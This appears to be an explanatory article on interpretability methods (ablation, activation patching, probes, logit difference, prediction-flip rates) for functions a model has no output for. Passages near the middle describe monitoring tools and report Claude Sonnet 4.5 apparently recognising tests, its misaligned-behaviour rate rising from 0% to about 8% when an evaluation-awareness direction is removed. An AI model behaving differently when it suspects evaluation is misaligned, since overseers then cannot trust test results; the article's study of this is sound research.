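# Measuring what a component does when the model has no output for that function

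## What does it mean for a model to have no output for a function?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Much of this research involves disabling or altering one part of a network while it runs and observing how the output changes. If a language model then no longer completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", that part played some role in producing the answer.

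The method needs an output in which the effect can appear, and many functions have none. Language models output words, not part-of-speech tags, although they may well work out internally whether a word is a noun. A network that sorts photographs into cats, cars and teapots may contain units that respond to faces, even though the network has no label for faces. Researchers who suspect that a part performs such a function can still switch it off, but they have no obvious place to look for the effect.

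### From activations to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or word fragments) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer adds to these vectors, and the running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers use neurons to process information within each position. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass.

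A component is any part of a model that a researcher can alter separately. It can be an attention head, a neuron, a layer, a weight matrix, or a direction in activation space (a particular weighted combination of activations).

Words come in only at the very end. The model produces the next token from the final vector at the last position, which, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains, already draws on every earlier token through attention. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts that vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

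p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The conversion from logits to probabilities is also far from linear. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to one logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

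### Ablation, patching and probes

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with another value. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the value the component took on a different input. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component, and the replacement value can affect the result.

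Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and records the output. In the third run, the researcher uses the Colosseum prompt again but replaces one component's activation with its saved Eiffel Tower value. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component affects which landmark the model responds to.

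The input we patch from determines what the experiment tests. The activations on "The Colosseum is in" reflect which landmark the text names, that it is in English, and that it states a fact about a location. Ablation may disturb all three at once. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence changes the language, as Heimersheim and Nanda show.

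A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read some property from a network's activations, using examples for which the property is already known. Probing does not intervene on the network, and the network never receives the probe's prediction. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes this disconnect between the probe and the model as a main limitation of the method.

### The easy case

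The correct completion of "The Colosseum is in" has a logit. The residual stream is the sum of what the components have added, and the step from there to the logits is linear apart from a rescaling, so we can compute each component's direct contribution to any logit. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) does this for Pythia-2.8b, an open language model, on the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". One attention head in layer 23 adds about 1.26 to the logit of "Italy". About 0.96 of that comes from its attention to the words for the Colosseum and about 0.30 from its attention to "is in the country of". When the prompt names the Eiffel Tower instead, the same head adds about 1.59 to the logit of "France".

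This covers only the head's direct effect and leaves out whatever it does by way of later layers. Patching can include those indirect effects, and here too there is a natural unit, the logit difference: the logit of one named answer minus the logit of another, say "Paris" minus "Rome". Zhang and Nanda scale the change so that different prompts are comparable:

effect = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

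The clean prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the corrupted prompt is about the Colosseum. A score of 0 means the patch restored none of the "Paris" answer, and a score of 1 means it restored all of it.

Suppose a head marks whether "book" is a noun ("a book on the table") or a verb ("they book a table"). Ablating it will probably shift many logits a little, because word class affects almost any next word, but so does nearly everything else about a sentence. The model has no noun and verb logits whose difference could be measured. A large shift might mean that the head tags parts of speech, that it carries the topic, or that the replacement value disrupted the later layers. If the shift is small, it might be only because the next word in this sentence didn't depend on the tag. The same problem arises for a network that tracks a game board but outputs moves, and for an object classifier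 with units that respond to faces.

### Four ways of lacking an output

Functions can lack an output for quite different reasons, and how much an experimenter can hope to see depends on the reason.

Some functions have no output of their own but indirectly help the model produce another output. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue transcripts of the board game Othello. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, so it cannot output that a given square holds a black disc. Its training data contained no boards or rules, yet after training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A nonlinear probe could predict the state of each square from the model's activations with an error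 of 1.7% at the best layer, while the same kind of probe on an untrained copy had an error of about 26%.

Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe's output changed by one disc, and the predicted moves shifted towards those legal on the altered board. Simple linear probes had done badly, with errors above 20%, so the nonlinear probe might have been computing the board itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the later finding that the board is linearly readable and editable if one codes the squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In Othello-GPT, then, the hidden function does reach an output, but it is spread over the logits of many moves.

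Other functions affect the output only later in the text. Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The next token there is "His", so a measurement at that point could easily miss the rhyme. When the researchers injected the features for a different end word in 25 other poems, the new line ended with that word in 70% of cases.

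In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for a planned word appeared in only about half the poems examined. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested small open models and found that they instead select the rhyme only when they output it. The paper suggests that size explains the difference, and estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than these models.

A model can also have functions that training never tied to any output. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reviews work on networks that had learned only to recognise objects, yet contained units tuned to the number of items in a picture. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* notes that selectivity for faces arises in such networks too. An object label stays the same whether the picture shows three dogs or four. The number units might still help with recognition in some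 way nobody has noticed, but it is equally possible that they have no effect. As an extreme example, *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports an average of about 250 face-selective units, out of 43,264 in the layer, in networks with random weights, where nothing has learned to use them.

Finally, the model may be an encoder with no task output. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision model with 7 billion parameters, trained on unlabeled images for no specific task. It takes in an image and returns features, which are vectors describing the image and its regions. Users keep the encoder frozen and can attach a small model of their own, for instance to detect objects. Ablating a component of DINOv3 changes the features, but determining whether anything in particular was lost requires attaching such a model, and the score then also depends on the attached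 model.

### Present, carried, used

Claims about hidden functions come in three strengths, which are easy to confuse. Information is *present* if a probe can recover it from the activations. A component *carries* the information if it reaches later parts of the network through that component, so that altering the component changes what arrives. The model *uses* the information if the output depends on it.

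*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a network that takes three numbers and has three hidden units. The first unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds a copy of the third number. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the output. For the input 2, 3, 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers 2 + 3 perfectly, but replacing the 5 with any other number leaves the output at 9.

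Larger models show the same gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that when a model answered wrongly, a probe on the final layer could still identify the correct answer with 0.739 accuracy, 37 times chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for true and false statements on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

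In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on three families of open models as they wrote rhyming couplets. The probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, most clearly in the largest models. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a prompt with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever switched, and kept using the rhyme word of the first line. All three models therefore have information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma uses it there.

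Patching single heads in Gemma had no measurable effect, but patching five heads together, only along the path from the rhyme word to the line break, produced the other rhyme 57% of the time. These rates come from five pairs of prompts, and the 63% rate has a confidence interval from 48% to 78%. The contrast between the models is much better supported than the exact rates.

Showing that a model does *not* use something is harder. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the latest one still open. The nesting depth was readable from the residual stream, but removing the directions that encoded it did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered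 accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. But when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the inputs from which attention computes its targets, they found that the depth and distance directions play a part in finding the partner, so the removal experiment had shown only that depth was unused at one place in the network.

### Necessary to maintain, sufficient to restore

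A component can matter to a behaviour in two ways, which Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish using an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize".

If we patch the head's output from a prompt of random words into the "Nobel Peace" run, the model no longer predicts "Prize", so the head is *necessary to maintain* the behaviour. If we instead patch the head's correct output into the run on random words, "Prize" does not come back, because the neuron still lacks "Peace" as an input. The head is therefore not *sufficient to restore* the behaviour. The neuron is both necessary to maintain the behaviour and sufficient to restore it. When two heads do the same job, either one may be sufficient, and neither is necessary.

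Both tests require a behaviour that can break or return, such as the word "Prize". For a function without an output, researchers have to put something in its place:

- A constructed output is a prompt or an added task that turns the hidden property into an answer with a logit of its own.
- The prediction-flip rate is the share of inputs on which an intervention changes the model's top prediction, whatever that prediction is about.
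- KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the whole output distribution after an intervention lies from the original one.
- A downstream probe sits after the altered component, and researchers compare its reading before and after the intervention.
- Removal of a property, the approach of *Amnesic Probing* (2020), erases one kind of information from the activations, such as part of speech in the language model BERT, and records what happens to the model's ordinary predictions.
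- A behavioural battery gives the intact and the altered model the same fixed set of varied tests and compares the two profiles of scores.

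## Can an output be constructed for the function?

A language model has no token for "this word is a verb", but the likelihood of some ordinary tokens depends on word class. After "She wanted to book", the next word is probably "a" or "the". After "She wanted the book", it is more likely to be "and" or a full stop. We can therefore use the logit of "a" minus the logit of the full stop in place of the missing verb output, and measure a component's effect on it much as we would measure its effect on the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome".

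Some hidden properties don't affect the next word. Researchers who study planning use an output that comes later in the text. Others get a report from the model itself or from a tool that translates its activations into words.

### Contrast prompts

The researcher writes two prompts that differ only in the hidden property, as far as possible. The researcher then chooses two words, r and r′, so that the first prompt favours r and the second favours r′. Finally, the researcher patches one component from the first run into the second and records how far the logit difference moves towards r.

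It is hard to make the prompts differ in only one property. The two "book" prompts differ in word class, but also in the word before "book", so a head that merely passes on the word "to" could score well without tagging anything. Heimersheim and Nanda show how to separate such properties with a prompt that opens "John and Mary went to the store" and continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct ending is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the correct ending "John", but it also moves the answer from the second name in the opening clause to the first. Patching between these prompts will find components that track either the name or its position. Swapping the two opening names as well gives "Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave", where the answer is still "John" but is in second place, as in the original. A component that has an effect when patching between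 the original and the first variant, but none between the original and the second variant, probably tracks position, for which the model has no token.

Patching can't detect anything that the two prompts have in common. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people. It misses any component that represents that the answer should be a country, since this is true of both prompts. We therefore can't conclude anything from a null result about a function that both prompts need.

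Logit difference suits these experiments because of the way a transformer builds its output. Let x be the final residual stream vector, c_i the vector that component i added to it, u_r the column of the unembedding for word r, and s the rescaling before the unembedding. Leaving out constant terms,

logit(r) − logit(r′) = (u_r − u_r′) · x / s = sum over i of (u_r − u_r′) · c_i / s

The formula sums one term from each component. It covers only direct contributions, and it is only nearly linear because s depends on the size of the whole vector x.

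Suppose a head always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. If "John" is the repeated name, the head always adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on how likely "Mary" already was. The subtraction also cancels any equal increase in both logits, so a head that promotes all names equally does not affect the difference.

The measure can give a false positive. Suppose the logit difference is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. A patch that damages the model so badly that all its logits become equal brings the difference to 0, halfway between the two, so it scores 0.5 without restoring anything. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately, because real restoration should raise the right answer, whereas damage mostly lowers the wrong one. This check matters even more for a constructed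 output, because words like "a" depend on many things besides the hidden property.

The choice between probability and logit difference can change what an experiment appears to show. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared them on GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. They were revisiting an earlier claim that the model retrieves a fact mainly at the last token of the subject. They patched five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, added up the effects at the last subject token, and divided by the total for the middle subject tokens:

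| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to the subject's embeddings | 1.74 | 0.77 |

By probability, the last token seems to dominate. By logit difference, it is barely ahead in one case and behind in the other.

Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the correct name less likely in sentences like the one about John and Mary. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that, and one of the two fell short of the detection threshold. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the probability was 0.0005, and the probability measure detected neither head, while logit difference still detected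 both.

Logit difference has the opposite problem, since it can rise while both words remain very unlikely. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports both logits and probabilities, partly because probabilities show how an answer compares with the rest of the vocabulary. Accuracy and rank are cruder still because they change only when an answer crosses a threshold.

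### An output that comes later

A planned word eventually appears in the text, so we can wait for it. It is harder to show that the model represented the word in advance and that this representation had an effect.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for calling something planning. The internal representation of a future word must cause the model to output that word later (forward planning) and to write a lead-up that suits it (backward planning). A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "The capital of Texas", and this might be why it later writes "Austin". But it would have written "is" in between anyway, so the second condition fails. A successful probe doesn't show that either condition is met. Hanna and Ameisen point out that one could predict many future tokens of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

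The second condition provides an immediate output. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP layer using many features, with only a few active at once and each ideally tied to one concept. Features for the planned word were already active at "is". Setting these features to zero lowered the probability of "an" on examples that the model had got right. Multiplying them by five raised it on examples that the model had got wrong, whereas boosting random features did not help.

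Neither intervention made much difference on examples that called for "a". A model can write "a" without looking ahead because it is the more common article. If Hanna and Ameisen had scored only the "a" examples, they would have concluded that the features did nothing.

The "an" result would not require reasoning back from the noun if the "accountant" feature happened to point towards the logit of "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen altered the planning features while holding all other features fixed, so that only direct effects remained. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm, and boosting them hurt performance about as often as it helped. Most of the useful effect must therefore run through other features, probably the ones that promote "a" or "an".

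Rhyming couplets gave a weaker result. Hanna and Ameisen took first lines of couplets, suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the line and boosted those for a different one. The largest Qwen-3 models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, against a normal rhyming accuracy of around 60%, so there was some forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the second line written under steering and from the original second line, then steered the model towards the new rhyme from each. It reached the new rhyme about equally often, so the earlier words of the steered line had not made that rhyme more likely. On this evidence, the models plan a rhyme in advance but do little to fit the rest of the line to it.

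Ma and Rui tested the first of these conditions in their patching experiments on Gemma-3-27B, since they scored only the final rhyme. Unlike a change in logit difference, a target rhyme is unlikely to result from general damage to the model. When Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the last word of the first line with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, the model almost never produced the target rhyme. When they used the activation from the other couplet, it produced that rhyme in up to 96% of completions for one pair of prompts.

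Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma ordinarily reads the rhyme from the line break, or whether the information there has an effect only when an experimenter inserts it. One of their results favours the first possibility. Patching the rhyme word itself changes the rhyme up to about layer 30, then its effect drops sharply, just as patching the line break starts to change the rhyme. If the later layers still took the rhyme from the original word, patching that word should still matter, as it does at every layer in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

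The future output can be an event in a story instead of a word. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters to "Write a long story" and collected 2,000 stories. Another language model found 23,355 events in them and labelled each with one or more types of change: within a character, in a relationship between characters, or in the outside world. Jung and colleagues then trained probes on the activations at the end of one event to predict the labels of later events.

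These probes beat the base rates for at least four events ahead in all four models. Much of that advantage could come from the story so far, since a quarrel makes later changes in a relationship more likely whether or not the model has planned any. Jung and colleagues therefore trained matching predictors on numerical representations of the text alone. The probes did better than both main text predictors only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 in average precision. This score reaches 1 when a predictor ranks every true case above every false one.

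At the second-highest strength, steering OLMo-3.1-32B one way along the direction that predicted a change in relationships raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering it the other way lowered the share by 24. Gemma's activations were the best predictors of the next event, yet steering Gemma either way reduced the share of relationship events, and its stories often degenerated.

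The OLMo result is weak evidence of planning. The intervention began at the end of the prompt and continued at every token, so it may have pushed the model towards relationships throughout without altering any plan. The other two kinds of event also changed in frequency, and even a random direction reduced the share of relationship events. The experiment shows that the direction can affect what OLMo writes. To show that the next event depends on what the model represents at the end of the current one, the intervention would have to be confined to that point.

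### Asking for a report

We could also ask the model whether "book" is a verb in a given sentence. "Yes" and "no" have logits, so the hidden property would then have an ordinary output.

Anthropic uses a related method to detect misuse of its models. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system appends a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a human should review it. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

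Instructing the model to assess a conversation is useful for catching misuse, but the assessment is not evidence about what the model represented while it was writing its response. The model can still read the conversation, so it could work out the answer when the instruction arrives. Similarly, a correct answer about the word class of "book" shows that the model can determine it when asked, but not that it does so when it reads the sentence normally.

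Translation tools work directly on activations, so they don't need an output for the function. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two modules that both start as copies of the model under study. The first describes an activation in text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, which encourages descriptions that contain the information needed to rebuild the activation. To test a component, one could compare the descriptions of a later activation before and after ablating it.

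Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. The training does not explicitly reward the text for being readable or faithful, and because the first module is a capable language model, it might add details that are plausible in context but play no part in the original computation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated in cases where it had not written this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to corroborate the findings.

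The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly, and the lens averages these tables over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, computes a table for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably surfaced the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, so when the original version didn't show a concept, the lens could have been at fault.

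Some of Anthropic's production monitors already rely on tools that translate activations into text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that these tools are needed because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only what the model writes may catch less. The team does not yet consider the tools dependable enough to be the main safeguard.

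A model may also be unable to report some functions at all. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* summarises the original work on the Jacobian lens as finding a sparse "workspace" of concepts that a model can put into words, which supports multi-step reasoning and is distinct from more automatic processing. Word-class tagging seems a good candidate for the automatic part. If so, a model might depend on it in every sentence without it appearing in a report on the workspace.

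### Does the component matter only for the report?

All constructed outputs share a weakness because the model needs separate mechanisms to produce the answer, and ablation can break those mechanisms while leaving the hidden function intact.

Constructing an output for a function can add steps to the task, as multiple-choice questions show. To answer "A", a model has to find the right answer and then match it to its letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues isolated the second step with questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four lettered colours. Every model they tested could give the colour as a word 100% of the time, but some did badly when they had to give the letter. In Olmo 7B Instruct, patching the output of layer 24 at the last token switched the chosen letter, both for the colour questions and for HellaSwag, a much harder test of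 how everyday situations continue.

If we asked this model whether "book" is (A) a noun or (B) a verb and then ablated the attention heads in layer 24, its answers would probably collapse. But its answers about corn would collapse too, so the result would not show that those heads identify parts of speech.

The first control is therefore a copying question, which has the same format and answer letters as the real question but states its answer in the prompt. If ablating a component impairs performance on both questions equally, the component probably handles the answer format.

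It also helps to restrict the ablation to the tokens before the question. These models process text from left to right, so the activations on "They book a table" are the same whether or not a question follows. The restricted ablation therefore affects only processing that would happen without the question. It isn't enough on its own, though, because the model might compute something at those tokens that is used only when a question follows.

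The decisive comparison is with ordinary text that contains no question. Here the contrast prompts come back in: does the same ablation also reduce the difference between "a" and the full stop after "book"? Taken together, the tests separate several roles that a component might have:

| Word-class question | Copying question | Ordinary text | Likely role of the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupted | Disrupted | Unaffected | Produces answers in this format |
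| Disrupted | Unaffected | Unaffected | Retrieves word class only for the report |
| Disrupted | Unaffected | Disrupted | Carries word class in ordinary use |
| Unaffected | Unaffected | Disrupted | Serves ordinary text by a route the report does not need |

"Unaffected" is the less secure entry in any of these rows, since another component may have taken over the work.

The two kinds of output can give different results for the same features. When Hanna and Ameisen steered models with the planning features from the article task, the models often wrote the planned word but seldom wrote "a" or "an" before it. Measuring only the noun would have shown a strong effect of the features, while measuring only the article would have shown almost none.

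Sometimes ordinary behaviour can replace the report. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The researchers suspected that the model was recognising the tests. They could check this without asking the model, by subtracting a direction associated with awareness of being evaluated. When they did, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The natural control is to subtract a random direction of the same size, because the OLMo stories showed that even a random push can change how a model behaves.

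None of these methods work for the number units in an object classifier, because the classifier cannot answer questions and none of its labels depend on number. The remaining option is to ablate the units and count how many of the classifier's labels change.

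## What does it show when an ablation changes the model's prediction?

When we ablate the number units in an object classifier, the share of pictures whose label changes is the prediction-flip rate:

flip rate = (1/N) × sum over inputs x of [top prediction after the intervention ≠ top prediction before]

N is the number of inputs, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they match. The count uses the model's own prediction before the ablation as the reference, so it can be computed without knowing the correct answers. It works on unlabelled photographs and ordinary text, including text in which nobody has found a word that depends on the hidden function.

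### Flips and accuracy

If an ablation turns 8 of every 100 answers from right to wrong and another 8 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same but the flip rate is at least 16%. The flip rate is higher if some wrong answers also change to other wrong answers.

A model's accuracy can stay almost the same while many of its answers change. This became known through research on compression, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely (quantization) or setting many of them to zero (pruning). In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped, meaning they went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When the researchers removed the last layers of Llama2-13b one after another, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU barely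 changed, while flips increased almost linearly. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the MMLU flip counts by 43%, so flip rates from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match.

Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right balance, even though a right answer to a four-option question can go wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers change much more easily. In Llama2-70b, the probability gap between the best and second-best options averaged 0.758 on MMLU questions the model answered correctly and 0.434 on those it got wrong. One form of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

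Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, give a more extreme example. They compressed a 27-billion-parameter model that picks one option from a fixed list, and tested it on 31,275 questions. About 1,000 answers changed, of which 436 got worse and 430 got better, for a net loss of six correct answers. Similarly, unchanged accuracy after an ablation doesn't show that the component was idle.

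### The threshold problem

Whether an ablation changes the model's prediction depends on the margin, which is the top probability minus the second. Almeida Felicio (2026) proves in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that the top token can change only if an amount of probability equal to at least half the margin moves between tokens. If the model gives one token 0.70 and the next 0.20, at least 0.25 has to move. If it gives them 0.41 and 0.39, 0.01 may be enough. An ablation that moves little probability can therefore flip a close prediction, while one that moves much more can leave a confident prediction unchanged.

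Predictions that flip were nearly always close to begin with. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examined quantized reward models, which pick the better of two answers. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of flips happened when the original margin was less than twice the typical size of the quantization noise.

The flip rate thus depends on the choice of inputs as well as on the component. For small interventions, Almeida Felicio derives an approximation:

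flip rate ≈ (density of inputs with a margin near zero) × (average change in margin) / 2

Here the margin is the difference between the top two logits. The formula divides by 2 because only changes that shrink the margin can cause a flip, and compression shrinks margins about as often as it widens them. A component would score twice as high on a set of inputs with twice as many close cases, even if its effect on each input were the same.

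In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Deepshik Sharma (2026) ran an experiment much like the one on the number units. The classifier sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families and has no labels for parts such as landing gear or windows. Sharma used an auxiliary network to split its activations into features, and selected eight that seemed to respond to such parts. Suppressing one of these throughout the picture lowered the margin by 0.113 logits on average, compared with 0.001 for a random feature. But it never changed the predicted family in any of the 50 pictures tested for each feature, so the flip rate alone does not distinguish the aircraft-part features from random ones.

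Sharma also blurred the area of the picture where each feature was most active. For a feature that responds to flap track fairings, the pods under an aircraft's wings, this lowered the margin by 6.3 and flipped 54% of predictions. For one that responds to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737, it lowered the margin by 5.7 and flipped only 4%. The margin was probably much larger for the 737s to begin with.

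### Who gets the credit?

Thresholds also cause problems when several components contribute to one prediction. Suppose a model prefers "Paris" to "Rome" by 2.5 logits. Five heads each add 1 to this lead, and everything else together subtracts 2.5. Ablating any one head leaves a lead of 1.5, so the prediction stays the same and all five heads score zero. If we ablate them in sequence, the first two change nothing and the third flips the prediction. The third head then looks decisive, but any of the others would too if ablated third. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of both errors and recommend continuous measures for finding which components matter.

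Counting how many components must be removed before the prediction changes gives a graded measure. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, did this with a small language model built like GPT-2, treating each MLP neuron and each channel of an attention head as a component, 46,080 in all. Oskin ranked the components by their direct contribution to the predicted token and removed them in order, starting with the largest. The prediction typically changed after 13 removals. Removing the top 128 changed nearly every prediction, whereas removing 128 at random changed at most 5%. Some predictions did not change no matter how many components on the list were removed.

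Redundancy is one possible reason a prediction survives an ablation. Oskin also searched for small sets of components that could produce the same token with all the others at that position set to zero. When two searches started from different places, a fifth of the resulting pairs of sets had no components in common. With this redundancy, an unchanged prediction is weak evidence that the ablated component does nothing.

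The flip rate also doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the effect. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that labels pictures by matching them with text. Removing the most influential concept from CLIP's representation flipped 5.9% of predictions, and removing the top ten flipped 16.9%. The average drop in the logit grew more than sevenfold, while the flip rate didn't quite triple, presumably because the predictions with the smallest margins flip first.

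### Flips in generated text

A language model predicts one token at a time, and each prediction depends on the text so far. Suppose the intact model writes "The train leaves at nine" and the ablated model writes "At nine the train leaves". The meaning is the same, but no word matches the one in the same position. After the first difference, the two models are continuing different texts, so we can't treat the later mismatches as separate effects of the ablation.

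Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent Token Metrics*, avoid this by letting only the original model write. They feed its text to the altered model and record which token the altered model would have chosen at each position. Both models then always have the same preceding words, and a single forward pass is enough to compare them. This gives two measures:

- The first divergent token is the number of generated tokens before the first disagreement.
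- The share of divergent tokens is the number of disagreements divided by the number of generated tokens. It is the flip rate, with every position counted as an input.

The usual alternative was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. Deiseroth and colleagues removed 0.1% of the weights from single components of Llama-2 models, choosing either the smallest weights or random ones. The first divergent token distinguished the two cases, while perplexity did no better than guessing. In another comparison, two quantized versions of Llama2-7B had perplexities of 5.490 and 5.489, but the first diverged from the original model after an average of 54 tokens and the second after 72.

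Deiseroth and colleagues also used the measure to decide how heavily to prune each weight matrix of Llama2-13B. In the version that kept a quarter of its weights, 40 of the 160 attention matrices had lost more than 90% of their weights, and 15 had lost all of them. The researchers trained the model further between rounds of pruning, so the result shows only that it could learn to work without those 15 matrices, not that the original model made no use of them. The pruned model's text still diverged from the original's after 5.5 tokens on average.

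The threshold problem affects both measures, but it affects the first divergent token more, because one near-tie early in the text can end the count. More recent work uses the share of divergent tokens. Almeida Felicio measured this share in 802 altered copies of 19 open models, some with whole layers removed. It closely tracked the average amount of probability that had moved between tokens, with a median ratio of 1.05 between the two.

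Feeding in the original text can also hide the effect of ablating a component that plans ahead. If we ablate a component that selects a rhyme but supply the words that the intact model wrote before the rhyme, the ablated model may be able to infer the rhyme from those words. To test such a component, we need to have the ablated model write the line itself, and we should score the feature of interest, such as the final rhyme, instead of whether the tokens match the original text.

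### What flips reveal about a hidden function

If ablating the number units changes a label from "dog sled" to "husky", that label depended on the units, at least under this kind of ablation. The change doesn't show that the label depended on *number*, because the units might also respond to snow or harnesses, or the replacement value might have disrupted later layers. When a model has no output for a function, a changed label is always evidence about some other prediction, and only the pattern of changes can link the units to the function.

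The first part of that pattern is which inputs flip. If "dog sled" pictures with several dogs often flip, while equally close cases with one dog seldom do, the number of dogs becomes a more plausible explanation. We have to match the two groups on margin, because otherwise the group with more close cases will flip more often whatever the component does.

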